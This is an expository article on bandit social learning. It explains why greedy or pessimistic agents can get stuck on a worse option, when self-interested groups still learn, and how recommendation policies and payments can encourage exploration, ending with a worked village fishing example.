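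If both means lie between one third and two thirds, the condition on initial reviews requires only 3 per arm for greedy agents but 579 for $\eta=1$. Some such condition is necessary because, with fewer than $\eta$ reviews, the interval can stretch from 0 to 1. If everyone were then optimistic about the better arm and pessimistic about the worse one, they would all choose correctly without learning anything. When there are too few initial reviews to meet the condition, a second theorem shows that failure still occurs with a probability that depends on $\eta$ but not on $T$, although a limited number of agents may try the better arm first. The theorem assumes that agents treat the two arms alike when every review so far is bad, and that they are no less likely to choose an arm when its reviews are all good instead.

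### Why the worse arm can hold its lead

The proof generalises the example with ten reviews. It uses two thresholds, $q_1 < q_2$, both a little below the worse arm's true mean. The better arm starts unluckily if its average after the initial reviews is at most $q_1$. The worse arm holds up if its average never falls below $q_2$, however many agents choose it.

Suppose both things happen. The better arm has only its initial reviews until an agent chooses it, so until then its score is at most $q_1+\sqrt{\eta/N_0}$. The worse arm has at least $N_0$ reviews, so its score is at least $q_2-\sqrt{\eta/N_0}$. If the thresholds are more than $2\sqrt{\eta/N_0}$ apart, the worse arm has the higher score, so each agent in turn chooses it and no one ever chooses the better arm.

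The thresholds sit at a distance of order $\sqrt{(1+\eta)/N_0}$ below the worse arm's mean. An unlucky start of that size has probability at least $e^{-O(\eta+N_0\Delta^2)}$. It is common when the gap between the arms is small, because the average of $N_0$ reviews often misses the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$.

The worse arm's average can stay above a threshold forever, though this is less obvious, since every kind of bad run will occur over a long line. A run of bad reviews has little effect on an average that already includes thousands of them, so nearly all the risk of falling below the threshold comes early.

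For example, suppose a kettle pleases half its buyers and the threshold is 0.4. A gambler starts with 1 franc and bets against the kettle. Each good review multiplies the gambler's money by 0.61, and each bad one multiplies it by 1.39. The bet is fair because good and bad reviews are equally likely and the average of 0.61 and 1.39 is 1. With these multipliers, the gambler has more than 1 franc exactly when the kettle's average rating is below 0.4.

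If the first review is good, the gambler has 0.61 francs left and would need to multiply this by more than 1/0.61 for the average to fall below 0.4. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying one's money by a factor $x$ is at most $1/x$ (Ville's inequality). So after a good first review, the average ever drops below 0.4 with probability at most 0.61. The first review is good half the time, so the kettle's average stays at or above 0.4 for ever with probability at least 0.5 × 0.39, or about 19 percent. The true probability is about 25 percent.

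By the same argument, the average reward of an arm with mean $p$ stays above a threshold $q<p$ with probability at least $p(p-q)$, so this probability is at least proportional to the distance $p-q$. A distance of order $\sqrt{(1+\eta)/N_0}$ gives the first factor in the theorem, and the unlucky start gives the second. The factors multiply because the two arms' rewards are independent.

### Agents with beliefs about the arms

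The theorem so far takes the means as fixed. In a second version, agents start with a shared belief about how good each arm is likely to be, called a *prior*, and the actual means are drawn at random from this prior. There are no initial reviews. Each agent correctly updates the prior using all earlier rewards and picks the arm with the higher expected reward.

Suppose the agents expect 60 percent of users to like the first arm and 50 percent to like the second. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the chance that nobody ever tries the second arm is at least the gap between these expectations, here 0.1. The result holds for any prior, including those in which the quality of one arm is evidence about the other.

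The proof, credited to Mark Sellke, tracks $Z_t$, the expected value of the first arm's mean minus the second's, given everything agent $t$ can see. The starting value is $Z_1=0.1$. Agent $t$ chooses the second arm only if $Z_t \le 0$.

A single review can move $Z_t$ up or down, but on average it leaves it where it was. If agents could predict that the next review would raise their estimate on average, they should have raised it already. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. Now follow $Z_t$ until somebody is about to choose the second arm, or until the end of the line if nobody does, and let $Z_\tau$ be its value at that point. The rule for when to stop uses only what has already happened, and such a rule cannot change the average of a martingale over a line of limited length, so

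$$0.1=\mathbb{E}[Z_\tau].$$

If somebody was about to choose the second arm, $Z_\tau$ is at most 0. Otherwise it is at most 1, because both means lie between 0 and 1. The average of $Z_\tau$ is therefore at most the probability that nobody tries the second arm, which must be at least 0.1.

The true probability is usually higher than 0.1. It would equal 0.1 only if the agents who stayed with the first arm always ended up certain that it was perfect and the second worthless. If no evidence could push the expected difference between the arms above 0.5, the same argument would give a probability of at least 0.2. If everyone already knows that the first arm's mean is exactly 0.6, no review can change the comparison, so it is certain that nobody will try the second arm.

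Ignoring the second arm does harm only if it is the better one. When beliefs about the two arms are independent, agents decide whether to try the second arm based only on how the first performs, so they are as likely to ignore an excellent second arm as a poor one. Suppose the first arm is known to have a mean of 0.6 and the second is equally likely to have any mean between 0 and 1. The second arm is better 40 percent of the time, by an average of 0.2 in those cases, so a group that never tries it loses an average of 0.08 per agent compared with someone who knows both means.

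Banihashem and colleagues prove that with less extreme priors, the expected loss still grows in proportion to the number of agents, though the rate they guarantee can be very low. If the first arm's mean is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and the second's anywhere from 0 to 1, their formula guarantees a loss of at least two pleased customers in every 100,000. The actual loss may be far larger.

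The results extend to more than two arms. For any group of arms, the chance that nobody ever tries any of them is at least the highest expected mean outside the group minus the highest inside it. In the version with fixed means, extra inferior arms can make failure more likely, since any one of them may look good enough to keep customers away from the best arm. Having several good arms makes failure less likely, because all of them would have to start badly.

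### How fast the loss grows

If agents never choose the better arm, each one loses $\Delta$ on average. If this happens with probability $p_{\text{fail}}$, the collective regret satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(T)\ge \Delta\cdot p_{\text{fail}}\cdot T.$$

The failure probability does not shrink as the line gets longer, so regret grows linearly. Standard bandit algorithms do much better, with regret of at most the order of

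$$\min\!\big(1/\Delta,\sqrt{T}\big)\cdot\log T.$$

UCB1, a well-known bandit algorithm, adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the bonus is larger for arms with fewer trials. Its regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. For a fixed gap between the average rewards of the best arm and the others, no algorithm can improve on this growth rate by more than a constant factor.

With the kettles that please 60 and 50 percent of buyers, greedy customers lose about 35 pleased buyers in the first thousand and 35,000 in the first million. Leaving out constant factors, the formula for good algorithms gives losses of 69 and 138. Greedy behaviour may well be the better choice when there are few buyers, because exploration also loses some pleased buyers. Zhou and colleagues make this point about drug trials and product launches, which end on a date set by someone else. Greedy behaviour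 causes large losses only when many people come after the early ones.

### Optimism helps, pessimism does not

An optimistic customer, who overrates products with few reviews, may buy a neglected kettle that a greedy customer would avoid. Suppose the worse kettle averages close to 0.5 over many thousands of reviews, and only two of the better kettle's ten buyers were pleased. An optimist with $\eta=1$ scores the better kettle at 0.2 + √(1/10), or about 0.52, and buys it. If only one of the ten was pleased, the score is 0.42, and the optimist avoids it too. The chance that at most one of the ten is pleased is only 0.17 percent, whereas the chance of at most four, which would deter a greedy customer, is 16.6 percent. The better kettle may still lose its customers later if the next few reviews are also bad.

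Banihashem and colleagues prove that when every agent is an optimist with the same $\eta$, regret is at most the order of

$$T\,e^{-\Omega(\eta)}\,\Delta\,\big(1+\log(1/\Delta)\big)+\frac{\eta}{\Delta},$$

where $\Omega(\eta)$ is at least some constant multiple of $\eta$. The first term is the loss from failures. It is proportional to $T$ but shrinks exponentially as $\eta$ rises, which matches the failure theorem: the guaranteed chance of failure also shrinks exponentially in $\eta$, and no proof could show that it shrinks more slowly than that for all η-confident agents. The second term is the price of trying the worse arm too often out of optimism, and it does not depend on the length of the line.

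The linear term disappears only if $\eta$ grows like $\log T$, which is in effect how UCB1 works. For a million customers, that means an $\eta$ of about 14, leaving out constants. A customer that optimistic would treat a kettle that pleased 30 of its 100 buyers as if it had pleased 67 percent. Ordinary optimism reduces the loss, but no fixed $\eta$ makes the loss per agent go to zero.

In the most general version of the bound, each agent is an optimist with probability $q$, and the others may behave in any way that their own, possibly wider, intervals allow. The failure term stays the same and the second term is divided by $q$. If one customer in a hundred is an optimist, the group takes about a hundred times as long to get the reviews it needs, but this delay still does not depend on $T$. Once the optimists have bought the better kettle often enough, its average rating is reliable, and the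 other customers, including pessimists, have to follow it. The optimists buy what looks best to them, and others benefit from their mistake, just as people in the urn experiments benefit from those who trust their own draw too much. Psychologists have documented optimism widely, but Banihashem and colleagues do not suggest that optimists are typical.

Pessimistic agents do no better than greedy ones. Suppose one kettle has an average of 0.6 from 10 reviews and another has 0.5 from 1,000. A greedy customer buys the first. A pessimist with $\eta=1$ scores the first at 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28 and the second at 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47, and buys the second. Pessimism penalises the arm with few reviews, which is the one that needs more reviews. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any mixture of pessimists, a 0-sampling failure has a probability of at least the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, as with greedy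 agents, provided the gap is small and $N_0$ is large compared with the highest $\eta$. This bound does not shrink exponentially as $\eta$ rises, unlike the bound for η-confident agents in general.

A milder form of optimism works well over short horizons. Zhou and colleagues study agents who stay greedy but compare the scores $(S+\alpha)/(N+\beta)$ instead of averages, where $S$ is the number of pleased buyers, $N$ is the number of purchases, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed numbers. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0$, for example, each kettle's score includes five fictitious pleased buyers. Their effect shrinks as real reviews come in, but they lead customers to test a kettle more thoroughly before giving up on it.

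Their approximate formulas put the chance of settling on the worse of the 60 and 50 percent kettles at about 0.8 percent, compared with over a third without the credit. The extra testing results in about five fewer pleased customers in total. Over a thousand customers, the loss is therefore at most about 6, compared with about 35 for greedy customers. Over a million it is nearly 800, because the remaining chance of failure adds to the expected loss with every purchase. A credit of 20 would reduce the loss over a million customers to about 20. The right amount of optimism therefore depends on how many customers are still to come, which an individual customer can't know and has no reason to care about.

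### Simulations

The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so they do not determine how often failures happen in a line of realistic length. The revision of *Bandit Social Learning* therefore adds simulations of 1,000 agents who are all equally optimistic or pessimistic. The arms have means of 0.55 and 0.45 in one setting and 0.51 and 0.49 in the other. Banihashem and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times and, for every point in the line, counted the runs in which all agents from that point on chose the worse arm.

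Substantial failures occurred in both settings, and they became more common from optimistic agents to greedy ones to pessimists. The line was lengthened to 10,000 agents for the more optimistic ones, to make their rarer failures easier to see. Counting as failures the runs in which a few agents still chose the better arm would have made little difference.

The count is most informative near the start of the line. A run in which only the last ten agents chose the worse arm also counts as a failure from that point on, but it is little evidence of whether the group was stuck. The small-gap setting is a mild test of self-interest, because even if all 1,000 agents chose the worse arm, they would please only 20 fewer customers in total, and any method needs thousands of trials to tell a 51 percent arm from a 49 percent one.

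### Customers who choose more than once

All these customers buy once, so none gains anything from testing a kettle. Someone who plans to buy several has a reason to experiment, because the first purchase may improve the later ones. If many customers each explored a little, their tests might together provide enough information.

The 2026 paper by Banihashem and colleagues shows that agents usually do not explore enough even when each makes $m$ choices in a row before the next one arrives. An agent may care about the total reward, or about the best result, for example when asking an AI system for several versions of a picture and keeping one. An agent may also care about the worst result, for example when relying on a car's autopilot, where a crash must be avoided. Agents can skip a choice, and each choice they make has a small cost. They share a prior and plan all their choices optimally.

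Suppose agents initially believe that the second kettle is equally likely to have any chance between 0 and 1 of pleasing a buyer, so they expect it to please half its buyers. After two bad reviews, their estimate falls to 1/4. If a customer who plans to buy twice tried this kettle first and liked it, her estimate would rise only to 2/5. If she expects the first kettle to please more than 2/5 of its buyers, she would still choose it for her next purchase, so she has no reason to try the second. The next customer has the same evidence and reasons the same way, so two bad reviews can permanently stop people from buying an excellent kettle.

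When customers buy more times each, it takes more bad reviews of a kettle to make testing it pointless. For customers who buy ten times each and start with the same belief, ten bad reviews in a row are enough, unless the first kettle's record gets much worse. A kettle with a high mean rarely gets ten bad reviews in a row, but it can happen. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $m$, failure has a positive probability and expected regret grows linearly with the number of agents, provided the cost of a choice is small enough and agents don't care about the order of their rewards. Their lower bound on the failure probability falls exponentially as $m$ grows, and how fast the actual probability falls is an open question.

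This argument depends partly on the costs. Without costs or the option to skip, an agent that cares only about its best result has nothing to gain or lose from later choices once its first has succeeded. If it then picks an arm at random, it explores by accident, and the group learns which arm is better.

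## When self-interested groups do learn

A greedy group stays with the worse kettle because its purchases give it no information about the better one. Some groups get that information anyway, without any member seeking it. It can come, for example, from reviews of a related product or from customers with other tastes.

### When one arm reveals another

Suppose customers know that one kettle pleases 60 percent of its buyers and the other 50 percent, but not which is which. A review of either kettle is then evidence about both. The blue kettle is better, but its first review is bad and the red kettle's first review is good, so people buy red. Red then pleases only about half of its buyers, which fits a 50 percent kettle better than a 60 percent one. If customers act on whichever possibility has the smallest squared error across all the reviews, they first switch to blue after 20 to 30 purchases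 on average.

Now add a third possibility, which happens to be false:

| Possibility | Red pleases | Blue pleases |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% |
| Second (true) | 50% | 60% |
| Third | 50% | 40% |

If blue's first review is bad, nobody ever buys blue again. Red's reviews gradually rule out the first possibility, but they are equally likely under the second and third. Only blue's reviews could distinguish those two, and the one bad review is more likely under the third, where red is the right choice. The chance of a bad first review is 40 percent, so the extra possibility makes the group fail at least 40 percent of the time.

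Slivkins and colleagues call the third possibility a *decoy*. A decoy is a possible set of average rewards in which some inferior arm keeps its true average but is the best arm. A problem without a decoy is *self-identifiable*, which means that anyone who knows the true average of an inferior arm also knows that it is inferior. For any finite list of possibilities, greedy behaviour succeeds if the problem is self-identifiable and can fail otherwise. When it succeeds, regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of agents, however many reviews the group starts with. If there is a decoy and each arm starts with one review, the group has a positive chance of choosing the decoy's arm for ever, so expected regret grows linearly. The guaranteed minimum chance can be tiny, though, when there are many arms or the possibilities are hard to tell apart.

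Two unrelated kettles are the extreme case. Any pair of averages is possible, so if one kettle pleases 50 percent of people, the other could still please 40 percent.

Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy behaviour succeeds without a decoy because the problem is easy. Any method succeeds there if it stops choosing an arm once the arm's average is known and another arm is known to be better.

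Knowing how the arms are related usually does not remove the decoys. Suppose a sauce comes in four versions, with a lot or a little salt and a lot or a little sugar. Its score is 3 × salt + 1 × sugar, where "a lot" counts as +1 and "a little" as −1. Diners know the form of this formula but not the numbers 3 and 1. The best version has a lot of both and scores 4. If the diners settle on the salty, unsweet version, they get 3 − 1 = 2. But they would also get 2 if the numbers were 1 and −1, and then their version would be the best of the four. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost every linear problem like this has a decoy. The same holds for two other standard structures, one in which similar arms have similar rewards and one in which rewards follow a polynomial curve.

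### Varied circumstances and tastes

The diners would escape from their decoy if the amounts in the recipe varied slightly from batch to batch and the reviews recorded them. In a batch with sugar at −0.8 instead of −1, the true score rises to 2.2, whereas the decoy predicts a fall to 1.8. People who always order the version that looks best will therefore find out that sugar helps.

Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, prove this in general for linear rewards. In each round an opponent may choose the features of every option in the most misleading way, but small random disturbances are then added to them. If the same unknown numbers apply to all options, greedy choosers need no initial data, and their regret over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

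$$\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{\sigma^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbances. Regret per round therefore shrinks to zero. But the disturbances have to be large enough to matter, since making them ten times smaller raises the bound a hundredfold.

The result changes if each option has its own unknown numbers. Agents learn nothing from variation in an option that nobody picks, so the group needs some initial reviews of each option. The number of reviews needed does not depend on how many agents arrive, but without them regret can grow linearly with the number of agents.

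Differences in people's tastes can also help a group learn. Suppose two coffees differ in strength, and half the customers like strong coffee exactly as much as the other half dislike it. If a bad batch makes the stronger coffee seem weak, customers who like strong coffee will buy the milder one by mistake. Those who like mild coffee will then buy the stronger one and complain that it is too strong, which corrects the mistake. Whatever customers believe about the two coffees, some of them will buy each one.

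Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call the general condition *covariate diversity*. Describe each customer by a list of numbers $X$, and let $u$ be any list of the same length. The condition is that

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0>0 .$$

Here $u$ is the group's current opinion, right or wrong, of how the two arms differ, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ selects the customers who would choose the first arm on that opinion. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is positive if these customers are varied enough to reveal everything about the arm. Each arm therefore always attracts at least a share $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of the customers, where $x_{\max}$ is the greatest length $X$ can have. In the coffee example $\lambda_0$ is ½ and $x_{\max}$ is 1,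 so each coffee gets half of the customers. With two arms, linear rewards and not too many nearly indifferent customers, the regret of greedy behaviour then grows only logarithmically, the best possible rate.

The guarantee no longer holds with a third arm. If there are three coffees, some customers buy whichever seems strongest and the others buy whichever seems mildest. If a bad batch makes the strongest coffee seem middling, nobody buys it again. For more than two arms, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy behaviour succeeds with some probability.

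Where variety does produce enough information, deliberate exploration adds little. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) studies greedy choosers in the setting with one set of unknown numbers and random disturbances, where new data arrive in small batches. It shows that the data they collect are enough to simulate a run of any other method, slowed down by some factor $Y$. After $t$ rounds, the greedy group therefore has at least as much information as the other method has after $t/Y$ rounds, and it chooses at least as well. Its average regret is within logarithmic factors of the best any method could achieve on the same problem.

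There is also empirical support for the greedy method. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, in which it had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Slivkins and colleagues describe the same line of experiments as mixed, because exploration was needed in some settings.

Reviews on a shopping website often reveal little about the reviewer. Raghavan and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and others in which later customers cannot see earlier ones' tastes. Greedy behaviour still works well there, but only under the strong assumption that every arriving customer has at least some fixed chance of preferring each option for reasons of taste. Linear rewards also matter, because they let a review from one sort of customer inform all the others. Slivkins and colleagues find that if people can only generalise to customers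 similar to themselves, almost every problem has decoys, however varied the customers are.

### Hundreds of good options

A group can also do well by luck if there are enough good arms. Suppose a website sells 100 kettles, and each one's chance of pleasing a buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The site has each kettle tested once, and then customers buy the one with the highest average result.

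A kettle that pleases 90 percent of its buyers has an even chance of keeping its average above 80 percent from the first review onwards. For a kettle picked at random, the chance is one in ten. If at least one kettle's average stays above 80 percent, greedy customers can't settle on a kettle that pleases fewer than 80 percent, because its average would eventually fall below the other's. The chance that at least one kettle's average stays that high is only 19 percent with two kettles, but 99.997 percent with 100. With 100 kettles, the best one may well still lose its customers early on, but there are others nearly as good.

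Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, prove that with $k$ arms of this kind the regret is at most of the order of $\max(k,\,T/k)$, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret from testing every arm once, and the second is the regret from settling on an arm that isn't quite the best. The bound is lowest when $k$ is about $\sqrt T$, and no method can then do better than the order of $\sqrt T$. If there are more arms than that, it is better to pick $\sqrt T$ of them at random and ignore the rest. In simulations, greedy choice from such a subset beat standard exploring algorithms, which used too many trials on mediocre arms. Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reach similar near-optimal bounds for problems with many, infinitely many or a continuous range of arms.

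If the number of kettles is fixed, regret again grows linearly with the number of customers. With 100 kettles and a million customers, the second term is 10,000, or one customer in a hundred.

The result also depends on the first hundred tests, which somebody else has to pay for because self-interested customers would not carry them out. Suppose customers know how the kettles' quality is distributed, so they expect an untried kettle to please half its buyers. They will then switch kettles only when their current one has more bad reviews than good ones. The kettle they settle on pleases about 81 percent of its buyers on average, however many hundreds are on sale, whereas the best of 100 pleases about 99 percent.

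### Several choices each

A customer who will buy again has her own reason to try different products. In some problems, two choices per person are enough for the group to learn which option is best. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins give an example with two arms whose rewards never vary, where each agent makes two choices and cares only about the better result. The first agent tries both arms because that gives her the best result available, and from then on everybody knows which arm is better.

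This fails when rewards are random, because one trial no longer shows how good an arm is. As the example of the website's customers showed, a few bad reviews can make a kettle not worth testing even for somebody who plans to buy ten times. Banihashem and colleagues prove this for the case where the second arm would still look worse than the first after $m-1$ more successes in a row, where $m$ is the number of choices per agent. With $m=2$, an agent who starts with the second arm would go back to the first whatever happened. If only the number of successes matters to her, she would do equally well taking the two arms in the opposite order. But after a success with the first arm she would have no reason to leave it. Starting with the second arm is therefore never her best plan, and induction extends this to any $m$.

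In their model, each arm's quality is drawn independently from a standard family of distributions. They show that, with probability at least $q^m$, the second arm is better by a fixed margin and yet agents choose it no more than a fixed number of times. Here $q$ is positive and depends only on the agents' initial beliefs. If each agent makes just two choices, the order of successes may matter. Failure still occurs in that case when, for example, the first choice is a trial run and only the second counts.

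How much a stuck group loses depends on what its members need, as some of the authors' AI examples show. Suppose one way of prompting gives a usable result 50 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and each user makes three attempts:

| What counts | Example | Worse way | Better way | Loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | three pieces of code, each useful by itself | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
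| Best result | three drafts of a CV, of which one is kept | 0.875 | 0.936 | 0.061 |
| Worst result | three job applications, all of which must be handled fairly | 0.125 | 0.216 | 0.091 |

These figures leave out the cost of making an attempt, such as the user's time. For the best and worst result, the failure occurs at any cost up to the full value of a success. Regret does depend on the cost, because when attempts are costly, even a user who knows the better way may gain little from it.

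### Agents who never leave

In some groups, people face the same choice forever and watch each other's results. Economists call this *strategic experimentation*, and the standard models come from Bolton and Harris (1999) and Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005). Banihashem and colleagues write that learning failures cannot happen in this line of work, essentially because "each agent alone can eventually learn the best arm". That holds for an agent who never stops experimenting, but the models assume that people value present income above future income, and such people may stop experimenting.

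Suppose a farmer's old crop earns 1 each season, and a new crop is equally likely to be worthless or good. If it is good, it earns 20 in one season out of ten and nothing in the others, or 2 a season on average. One success proves that it is good. The farmer values each season's income at 90 percent of the previous season's.

Let $p$ be the farmer's current belief that the crop is good. Planting it once more costs $1-2p$ in expected income that season. With probability $0.1p$ it succeeds, and the farmer then earns 1 more in every later season, which is worth 9 today. It is worth another try as long as

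$$0.1\,p\times 9\;\ge\;1-2p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\ge 0.345 .$$

Every bad season lowers the belief. After six it is 0.347, so the farmer tries once more. After the seventh it is 0.324, and the farmer goes back to the old crop permanently, because growing it reveals nothing about the new one. A good crop has seven bad seasons in a row with probability $0.9^7$, or 48 percent, so nearly half of all good crops are abandoned for ever, which is a learning failure in the full sense.

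The statement is closer to the truth for patient farmers. If next season's income counts 99 percent as much as this season's, the farmer gives up after 23 bad seasons and abandons 9 percent of good crops. At 99.9 percent, the farmer abandons 1 percent of good crops.

Adding more farmers does not lower the belief at which experiments stop, at least if everyone's behaviour depends only on the shared belief. At the lowest belief at which anyone still plants the new crop, a failure ends the experiment, so whoever plants it faces the same calculation as a farmer alone. If one of ten farmers tries the crop each season, the group stops after seven failures, just as a lone farmer would.

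Free-riding makes this worse. At a belief of 0.347, a farmer who runs a trial can expect to lose about 0.31, while every farmer who watches can expect to gain about 0.31 without running one, so each would rather a neighbour ran the trial. A planner would count the gains of all ten farmers and continue the trials until the belief fell below 1/11, which takes at least 22 failures. The planner would still abandon some good crops, though at most 10 percent, because the planner also discounts the future.

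In Bolton and Harris's model, by contrast, news about the risky option arrives gradually, and a good sign can bring other people back to it. This gives each person an extra reason to experiment, which partly offsets the free-riding.

### Recommendations that hide some of the evidence

A website cannot make its customers explore, but it can choose what they see. Suppose restaurant A is equally likely to deserve 8 or 4 out of 10, restaurant B is equally likely to deserve 10 or 0, and one visit reveals a restaurant's quality. Diners expect 6 at A and 5 at B, so the first goes to A. If A deserves 4, the next diner goes to B. If A deserves 8 and everyone knows it, nobody ever tries B, even though B has a 50% chance of being better.

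Suppose the site instead keeps the first diner's result private and only makes recommendations. It sends the second diner to B whenever A deserves 4, and also in one third of the cases in which A deserves 8. She knows this rule but not which case she is in. When the site recommends B, there is a 75 percent chance that A deserves 4, so she expects 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 at A, the same as at B, and has no reason to refuse.

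The third diner is easier to persuade. The site recommends B to him if nobody has tried it yet or if it has turned out to be better than A. Given that recommendation, he expects 7.5 at B and 6.5 at A, because the site often recommends B after a good result there. After three diners, the site has results from both restaurants and can send everyone else to the better one.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced this approach in 2014 and found the best policy for two options whose rewards never vary. Che and Hörner studied a related model in which information arrives continuously. Under the usual assumptions, the site only needs to send recommendations, because any richer message could be replaced by a recommendation of the choice it would lead to.

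The method requires some chance of bad news about the favourite. If A could not deserve less than 5.5, no recommendation would get a rational diner to try B first. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, show that, apart from some degenerate cases, a site can get people to explore an arm if and only if every other arm might be worse than people initially expect this one to be.

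### The price of persuading people

In "The Price of Incentivizing Exploration", Sellke and Slivkins measure what a site loses because its recommendations have to suit each customer. This loss is not always a ratio. Earlier methods multiplied regret by a factor that could be arbitrarily large, depending on people's beliefs, but their method reduces the loss to a one-off delay.

A review site can use Thompson Sampling, a standard algorithm that recommends each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. It tends to recommend arms that the data favour, so a recommendation is evidence that the arm is good. Once the site has enough reviews of every arm, this evidence outweighs any initial preference, and customers do best by following the recommendation. If customers expect every arm to be equally good at the outset, they do best by following the recommendations from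 the first round.

Otherwise the site needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\delta)$ reviews of each arm, up to a constant factor. $\delta$ is the probability of being best for the arm least likely to be best. $\varepsilon$ is the smallest average lead of one arm over another across all ordered pairs, where a lead counts as zero when the first arm is behind. If one kettle is equally likely to please any share of buyers from 20 to 100 percent, and another any share from 0 to 100 percent, the formula gives about 80 reviews of each.

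Most of the price lies in collecting those reviews. A simple argument limits how fast any site can do it. Let $n$ be the number of times the site recommends the blue kettle to the first $T$ customers. Each recommendation must leave blue looking at least as good as red, so the average of $n(\mu_{\text{blue}}-\mu_{\text{red}})$ can't be negative. If the site is certain to have blue tried, $n$ lies between 1 and $T$. The average is highest if $n$ is 1 whenever blue is worse and $T$ whenever it is better, and therefore

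$$T\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{\text{red}}-\mu_{\text{blue}})_+\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{\text{blue}}-\mu_{\text{red}})_+\big]},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ counts negative values as zero.

Suppose people expect red to please 60 percent of buyers and blue 40 percent. If each belief is about as firm as ten reviews would make it, the site needs at least 11 customers before it can be sure that one of them has tried blue. If each is as firm as a hundred reviews would make it, the site needs more than 4,000. The delay grows exponentially with the strength of people's beliefs, and Sellke and Slivkins show that no method avoids this. When beliefs are not too firm, their own method's delay is at most a fixed power of the shortest possible delay. As with the three diners, results from early tests make later recommendations more credible, so the site can include more tests among them.

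The exponential growth is less serious for new products. If people are familiar with only one product and have weak beliefs about the others, the delay grows only polynomially with the strength of their belief about the familiar one. Learning is harder when people already hold firm and different opinions about two products.

All of this assumes that customers share the same initial beliefs, reason perfectly and trust the site to keep to its announced rule. It also assumes that the site learns how every purchase turned out, but many buyers never write a review.

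### Selected histories and payments

A site can require less trust from customers by showing them some of its real reviews. Immorlica and others proposed a policy that shows each customer the full record of a subset of earlier customers, which the site chooses in advance. Suppose the first thousand customers think equally well of both kettles, and the site divides them into ten groups that see only their own group's reviews. Each group's first customer picks a kettle at random, so the chance that no group starts with the better one is 1 in 1,024. A group may still get stuck, but later customers who see all ten records will usually find plenty of reviews of both kettles. Raghavan and colleagues report that, with a fixed number of arms, such policies achieve regret close to the best any bandit algorithm can reach.

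A site can also pay people to explore, as Frazier and others proposed in 2014. Suppose everyone knows that restaurant A deserves a rating of 8. A diner who expects 5 at restaurant B will go there for a discount worth 3 points. Half the time, B turns out to deserve 10, and every later diner gains 2 points by choosing it over A. That is an average gain of 1 point per later diner, so three more diners make up for the cost of the discount.

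Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a site could charge each restaurant an entry fee to cover its first reviews. If people's initial beliefs are not too firm, the number of these reviews each restaurant needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of restaurants.

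## The same group measured both ways

Whether it is worth paying customers to test a neglected product depends on how many customers are still to come. The gap between the price of anarchy and learning failure depends on this number too. A small invented example shows both measures for the same group. Its figures, and any others below without a cited source, are original calculations, not published results.

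### One known bay and one untried bay

Each day a different visitor to a village takes out its only fishing boat and picks one of two bays. The known bay yields 0.6 kilos of fish a day. Nobody has ever fished the other. There is a 20 percent chance that it yields 1 kilo every day, and otherwise it never yields anything, so a single trip shows which is true. Each visitor fishes once and keeps the catch.

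A self-interested visitor expects 0.2 kilos from the untried bay, so he goes to the known one. Nothing that happens at the known bay changes this comparison, so the next visitor does the same, and nobody ever tries the other bay. With probability 0.2 the untried bay is the better one, in which case the village has a learning failure.

A planner could send the first visitor to the untried bay. That visitor expects 0.2 kilos, but every later one expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Whether the trip is worthwhile depends on how much the later days count. Suppose a kilo caught on one day is worth $\gamma$ times as much to the planner as a kilo caught the day before, where $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015) point out in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* that this is equivalent to the fishing ending after each day with probability $1-\gamma$.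 With $\gamma=0.95$ the fishing lasts 20 days on average, and with $\gamma=0.8$ it lasts 5.

Expressed as a steady daily catch, the planner's discounted total is

$$(1-\gamma)\times 0.2+\gamma\times 0.68=0.2+0.48\,\gamma .$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ this comes to 0.656 kilos, against 0.6 for the selfish visitors, so the planner explores and the price of anarchy is 0.656/0.6, or about 1.09. With $\gamma=0.8$ it comes to only 0.584, so the planner also sends everyone to the known bay and the price of anarchy is 1. The village still misses the better bay with probability 0.2, so learning can fail even when the price of anarchy is 1. The planner switches to exploring when $\gamma$ rises above $5/6$, which means the fishing lasts more than six days on average.

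### Planner or clairvoyant

Someone who knew from the start what the untried bay was like would catch 0.68 kilos a day on average. Against this clairvoyant benchmark, the ratio is 0.68/0.6, or 1.13, for both discount factors. It splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{clairvoyant}}{\text{selfish}}=\frac{\text{clairvoyant}}{\text{planner}}\times\frac{\text{planner}}{\text{selfish}} .$$

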